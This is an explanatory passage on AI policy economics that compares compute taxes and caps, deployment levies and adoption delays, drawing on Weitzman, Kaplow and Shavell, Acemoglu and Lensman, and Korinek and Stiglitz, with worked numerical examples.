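felipecalerof proposes such a combination, for use if AI begins to look catastrophically dangerous, puts many people out of work or improves itself faster than society can adapt. Each company would pay a tax on its yearly research compute above some threshold, at a rate that rises with the amount. Beyond the taxed range, a hard cap would forbid any more. A separate cap would limit the compute in any single training run, so that a company couldn't pour its whole allowance into one enormous model. Companies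 could earn a higher research cap by winning approval for a safety case, which is a documented argument that they can manage faster progress safely.

The table uses invented rates to show how the tax and the research cap work together. A unit of compute costs 1 before tax. The first 10 units are untaxed, the next 10 are taxed at 50%, the 10 after that are taxed at 100%, and the law forbids more than 30.

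| Company's research-compute budget | Units without the plan | Units with the plan | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| 120 | 120 | 30 | 15 |

The illustrative developer, with a budget of 30, loses a quarter of its research compute, which puts it about 22 weeks behind if that compute normally doubles every year. A year later its budget is 60, so it reaches the cap with 15 left over, and its research compute can't grow after that. For this reason felipecalerof favours caps that rise over time, at a rate officials can change as evidence comes in.

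felipecalerof objects to a flat token tax for two reasons. More capable AI does more damage if it is misaligned or badly misused, and the tax does not directly limit capability. The tax also falls equally on AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. felipecalerof concedes that the tax affects research indirectly through lost revenue, but regards a limit on compute as a far more direct control.

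To address job losses, the proposal taxes deployment at a rate that rises with a model's capability. This assumes that powerful models tend to replace workers while weaker ones tend to help them. If job losses instead depended on how much AI is in use, felipecalerof would prefer a flat rate, and if AI wasn't replacing workers, the tax would be unnecessary. Capability is hard to measure for tax purposes, and open-weight models again limit how high the rate can go.

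A deployment tax that rises with capability could slow research more than the flat tax it replaces, because it is partly a tax on making models more capable. Suppose a developer earns 100 from its current model and would earn 120 from a better one. If it absorbs a flat 10% levy, it keeps 90 with the old model and 108 with the new one, so the improvement is worth 18 instead of 20. If it absorbs a levy of 10% on the old model and 20% on the new one, it keeps 90 or 96, so the improvement is worth only 6. Someone who wants to slow only diffusion should avoid this tax, but someone who is also worried about research might welcome it.

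### Taxes or caps

If a government knew exactly what research compute was worth to companies and how much harm it did, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which is better when the government has to guess.

In another invented example, a company's first unit of research compute is worth 100 more to it than the unit costs, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The 50th unit does 50 of harm to other people. On the government's best guess, the company should stop at 50 units, and either a tax of 50 per unit or a cap of 50 units would achieve that. But every unit is equally likely to be worth 10 more or 10 less than the government thinks. A taxed company would then use 60 units or 40, while a capped company would use 50 either way.

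| | Every unit does 50 of harm | Harm rises by 4 with each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount of compute | 60 or 40 | 52 or 48 |
| Amount under the tax | 60 or 40 | 60 or 40 |
| Amount under the cap | 50 | 50 |
| Loss to society from the tax | 0 | 160 |
| Loss to society from the cap | 50 | 10 |

When every unit does the same harm, the tax gets the right answer whatever compute turns out to be worth, because the company knows its value and the tax tells it the harm. When harm climbs steeply, going ten units too far is very costly, and the cap prevents it. In general:

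advantage of a tax = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error (100 in the example), c is how fast the value of a unit falls (1), and b is how fast the harm from a unit rises (0 or 4). The formula gives 50 and −150, which match the table. A tax is better when c is larger than b.

felipecalerof applies this reasoning by using caps for catastrophic risks, where a small step might make the difference between safety and disaster, and taxes for social disruption, which probably grows gradually. But a cliff calls for a cap only if somebody knows roughly where it is. Suppose a catastrophe costing 5,000 is equally likely to begin at any of the first 100 units. Each unit then adds a 1% chance of losing 5,000, or 50 of expected harm, and the example is back in the column where the tax wins. People who wouldn't accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a gain of slightly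 more than 50 would still want the cap. A cap that rises slowly also gives testers time to find the cliff.

Another result in Weitzman's paper favours caps for AI more clearly. If compute tends to be most valuable to companies when it is most harmful, a tax lets them use more of it at those times. Suppose a breakthrough lets AI do much of the research, so that each unit of compute is worth 10 more to the company and does 10 more harm. The right amount of compute is still 50, but a company paying a tax of 50 would use 60. felipecalerof acknowledges this exception for anyone worried mainly about AI speeding up its own development.

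Taxes work better when they cover many companies with unrelated costs, because a single price leads the companies that can cut back cheaply to make most of the cuts. Only a few companies do frontier research, and a new method tends to raise the value of compute for all of them at once, so taxes have less of an advantage here.

The main economic argument for taxing carbon does not carry over directly to AI research. Economists mostly favour taxes in climate policy because a few years' emissions are a tiny part of the carbon already in the air, so the harm from one more tonne barely changes with the amount emitted, as *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) explains. But if AI research doubles every year, the latest year makes up half of all the research ever done.

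Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, point out that the case for caps depends on the tax having a single fixed rate. A tax that rose by 4 with each unit, in line with the harm, would lead the company to 52 or 48 units. A cap is itself an extreme tax schedule, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an unpayable rate above it. The rising tax and hard cap in felipecalerof's plan therefore form a single tax schedule, with a rate that rises up to the cap and is unpayable beyond it.

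The schedule is harder to set for several companies. If the danger depends on their total research, each company's rate should depend on what the others do, and Kaplow and Shavell note that nobody knows the total until the period is over. A schedule based on each company's own compute would charge ten medium-sized companies very little, even if together they used more compute than one very large company.

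### Operations and training data as the base

A tax on computing operations covers all research, but it is a poorly targeted way to slow research because it also covers serving customers. If the illustrative developer spends 30 on research compute and 40 on serving customers, more than half of the tax falls on serving customers. Faivre and Cen note that a sales tax on data-centre compute would also cover both training and use. They suggest taxing internal use as well, to reach developers that build their own data centres. This tax would be a fixed amount per unit because internal use has no sale price.

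They also warn that a levy on all training would discourage ordinary companies from adapting models to their own work. A computing threshold would avoid most of this problem, since adapting a finished model takes far less computing than creating one.

An early proposal by Sammet and Wale, written for a hackathon on slowing progress towards human-level AI, would tax training data. In its simplest form, the fee is the model's parameter count times the bytes of training data times a rate that depends on the type of data. Including model size keeps the fee low for research that runs a small program over a huge dataset, such as counting the most common words on the internet.

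In their example, the levy on a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 45 terabytes of text would be $1 billion, which they estimate is 200 times the cost of training it. At the same rate, the levy on a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 terabyte of text would be about $890,000, though a threshold could exempt the smaller model.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of data, so this fee is close to a tax on the operations in a training run. Like any threshold on single runs, it would let a developer pay nothing for most experiments by keeping them small, and final runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. The data measure also suits current training less well, because models now learn a great deal from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. A law would have to decide whether text that a model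 generates for itself counts as data.

### Telling research from customer service

A tax on research compute alone requires officials to know which chips are used for research. felipecalerof would start from developers' own records, which have to be detailed because compute is so expensive, and check them against customers' bills. Suppose a company reports using 60 units of compute to serve customers and 40 for research. If producing the tokens on customers' bills would take only 45 units, an auditor would ask how the company used the other 15.

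Some work is hard to classify even with honest records, such as generating training data or using a model in the finance department. Under the proposed rule, compute counts as research if the company controls it and the output benefits research in some way. That would include paid use of a rival's model. Read broadly, "in some way" could cover nearly everything an AI company does, since a chatbot's conversations can help train the next model.

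A company that labels research as customer service avoids the research tax but may owe the deployment tax, so its incentive to relabel depends on the difference between the two rates. If research is taxed at 50% and deployment at 10%, relabelling 100 of compute saves 40. Relabelling saves nothing if the rates are equal, which is the best argument for a uniform tax on all operations, even though such a tax is blunt. The cap on single training runs also limits relabelling, because a company would find it hard to present weeks of work on thousands of closely linked chips as customer service.

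### Splitting companies, and the companies behind

Rising rates and caps both reward a company for splitting up. In the invented schedule, a company with a budget of 60 gets 30 units of research compute. If it becomes three companies with 20 each, each can buy 16.7 units, for a total of 50. As a remedy, felipecalerof proposes adding up the compute of related companies. The obvious test of whether companies are related is ownership, which would miss three separately owned laboratories that share every result, though together they could do almost as much as a single one.

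Caps on each company also hold back only the leaders, so others catch up. This shortens the delay to the frontier and may be bad for safety. In the model of AI competition summarised by quevivasbien, rivals spend less on safety when they are evenly matched, and safety can be worst when one has a small lead, because those behind cut corners to catch up. A cap on the whole field's research compute would keep followers from gaining when the leaders slow down, though officials would have to divide the compute among companies. felipecalerof doubts that companies should simply trade allowances, as they do for carbon, because an operation at a frontier laboratory isn't as dangerous as one at a start-up.

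quevivasbien considers general changes in the price of compute an unpromising way to improve safety and prefers to make a tax or discount depend on what a developer does, such as passing a safety audit. The higher cap for companies with approved safety cases follows the same idea.

### Efficiency gains

Efficiency gains shrink the base of a tax on operations, and they also loosen a cap. If researchers find a way to get the same result with half the operations, a cap of 30 units allows work that used to take 60. Officials would have to tighten the limits as fast as researchers made these discoveries, which companies have a strong incentive to keep secret.

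Sammet and Wale would adjust their rates continuously and keep the formula simple so that mistakes matter less. Suppose officials set a fee of $1 trillion to make a dangerous model unaffordable, and a discovery then halves the number of parameters the model needs. A fee proportional to parameters falls to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. A steeply curved fee, designed to hit only the largest models, might fall by a factor of a million. This is a drawback of the sharply rising schedules that look attractive when harm rises steeply.

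Limits on total research compute slow the search for better methods, because developers use much of that compute for it. A cap on training runs alone leaves them free to keep searching. A company-level limit doesn't stop developers from learning from published research or from one another.

### What happens when a restriction ends

While a restriction lasts, chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better methods. When the restriction ends, developers can use all of these improvements at once. People who study AI policy call this unused potential an overhang.

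Suppose a developer's abilities depend on all the research it has done, its research spending has doubled every year for a long time, and the government then holds that spending flat for one year. When the freeze ends, the developer is about twelve weeks behind where it would have been. If its spending then jumps straight to the level it would have reached without the freeze, it is six weeks behind a year later and three weeks behind the year after that. The developer could make that jump quickly, because the chips it would have used for research may have been serving customers during the freeze.

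felipecalerof argues that a restriction should last through the "critical window", when AI is capable enough for safety researchers to learn a lot from it but not yet very dangerous. Say the window covers one doubling of total research, which normally takes 52 weeks. If the one-year freeze ended a year before the window opened, the developer would pass through it in about 49 weeks, because it would still be catching up. If the government instead froze spending as the developer entered the window, getting through would take about 75 weeks. An early pause therefore leaves slightly less time when time is most useful, and a late one adds almost half a year.

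The proposed remedies are to let limits rise gradually, so that less untapped potential builds up, and to lift them only once safety work has stopped making much progress. A tax eases automatically, because companies will pay more for research compute as it becomes more productive, but it therefore restrains them less each year. Waiting also gives methods and chips time to improve, which makes it cheaper for a small company or another country to exceed the limits. However, several years of lower demand for chips would slow their improvement, so the untapped potential might not grow as fast as a short pause would suggest.

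### When slower adoption is worth it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask whether society should slow the use of a risky technology at all. They model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that adopted it can't go back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

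An industry should wait as long as a year's benefit from adopting is smaller than the expected loss from being trapped. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster has about a 5% chance of arriving each year, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. An industry that adopts straight away therefore has a 0.5% chance of being trapped in the first year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). If it would gain 1 a year and lose 300 if trapped, the expected loss is 1.5, so it should wait. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% has fallen to about 8%, the expected loss is about 0.6, and the industry should adopt. (This keeps the gain and the loss fixed, whereas both grow in the full model.)

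In the paper's example, if a disaster would cause damage of one to five times an industry's output, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also reduces the loss from waiting, because more of the technology's total value lies in the distant future.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this if it equals the expected damage they ignore. But a single rate for every industry can't make industries adopt in the right order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which might be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would delay adoption in other industries before it delayed social media companies. Banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until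 a set date may work better.

The model assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate however few industries use it, so slower adoption does not slow research. If lower sales did slow research, potential damage would grow more slowly and there would be less reason to delay adoption, but people would also wait longer for the benefits. The model also assumes that damage occurs only in industries that use the technology, so it treats an AI system that a laboratory keeps to itself as harmless. It therefore supports taxing risky uses of AI but gives little guidance on frontier research that could be dangerous before release.

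The case for waiting also depends on people learning about harms simply as time passes. Gans (2024) examines the alternative in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If regulators discover harms by seeing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner, especially if adopters can reverse course. Each account seems right for some harms. Children have to use chatbots before anyone can learn how chatbots affect them, but testers can check whether a model helps with making bioweapons before it goes on sale.

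Gans also cites a study which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. This suggests that rules about selling a product can reduce research on it.

### Steering research towards workers

A government might care more about what research produces than about how fast it proceeds. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) contrast navigation systems, which let people without local knowledge work as drivers, with self-driving cars, which may replace drivers. They model a government that can't directly compensate people who lose out but can tax or subsidise companies' choice of technology.

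Suppose a company could develop an automated system that adds 102 to output or an assistant that adds 100, and workers would earn 10 more with the assistant. Without a tax, the company builds the automated system. With a tax of 3 on that system, it builds the assistant instead, which leaves output 2 lower and workers 10 better off. Korinek and Stiglitz write in an abstract of their 2026 version that steering is worth more when safety nets work badly. The value of steering rises at first as technology makes labour less valuable, then falls beyond a certain point, where redistribution becomes the better policy.

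Korinek and Stiglitz find that when production requires both machines and workers, a government trying to raise wages should favour improvements to the machines. Cheaper lorries, for example, create jobs for drivers. Software that lets one driver run two lorries makes each driver more productive, but it halves the number of drivers needed for the existing fleet.

Research responds fully to taxes in this model, because companies pick their technology directly from everything that is possible. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the opposite, that progress is fixed. The evidence on fuel prices and car patents supports some response in the direction of research, though experience with the old technology slowed it. A further difficulty is that AI developers sell the same general model for both kinds of use, so a levy might steer companies that build tools for dentists or accountants more easily than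 it steers a frontier laboratory. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest lighter taxes on labour, which would give employers less reason to want labour-saving technology and wouldn't require anyone to classify AI.

### Slowing diffusion alone

The case for slowing adoption but not research is strongest where workers can't easily change jobs. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) finds that it is best to tax robots until the current generation of routine workers retires. Younger people can train for other work, so keeping the tax after that would reduce output without protecting anyone who needed it.

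Levies are an expensive way to gain this time while AI prices are falling so quickly. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, a levy that doubled the price would delay a firm waiting for a cheap enough model by about 14 weeks. With a price elasticity of demand of −1, it would also halve use. In a market with sales of 100, buyers would lose benefits worth about 69 a year and the government would collect 50, for a net loss of about 19. The government could spend the 50 on retraining or wage insurance, which a clerk might well prefer to a 14-week delay.

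Delay could also leave the public less prepared. If a laboratory's models improve for another year while hospitals, schools and courts keep using what they have, those institutions will eventually face a larger change at once. Voters and legislators would know less about what AI can do when they decide how to govern it. felipecalerof opposes bans on new data centres partly because everyday use of weaker AI tests institutions before stronger models arrive. A levy on sales further widens the gap between the models laboratories have and those the public uses if developers respond by keeping their best models private or moving chips to research.

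Slowing research alone narrows the gap between the AI that laboratories have and the AI that the public uses. It would do little to protect clerks from automation, since a two-year-old model can already sort invoices.
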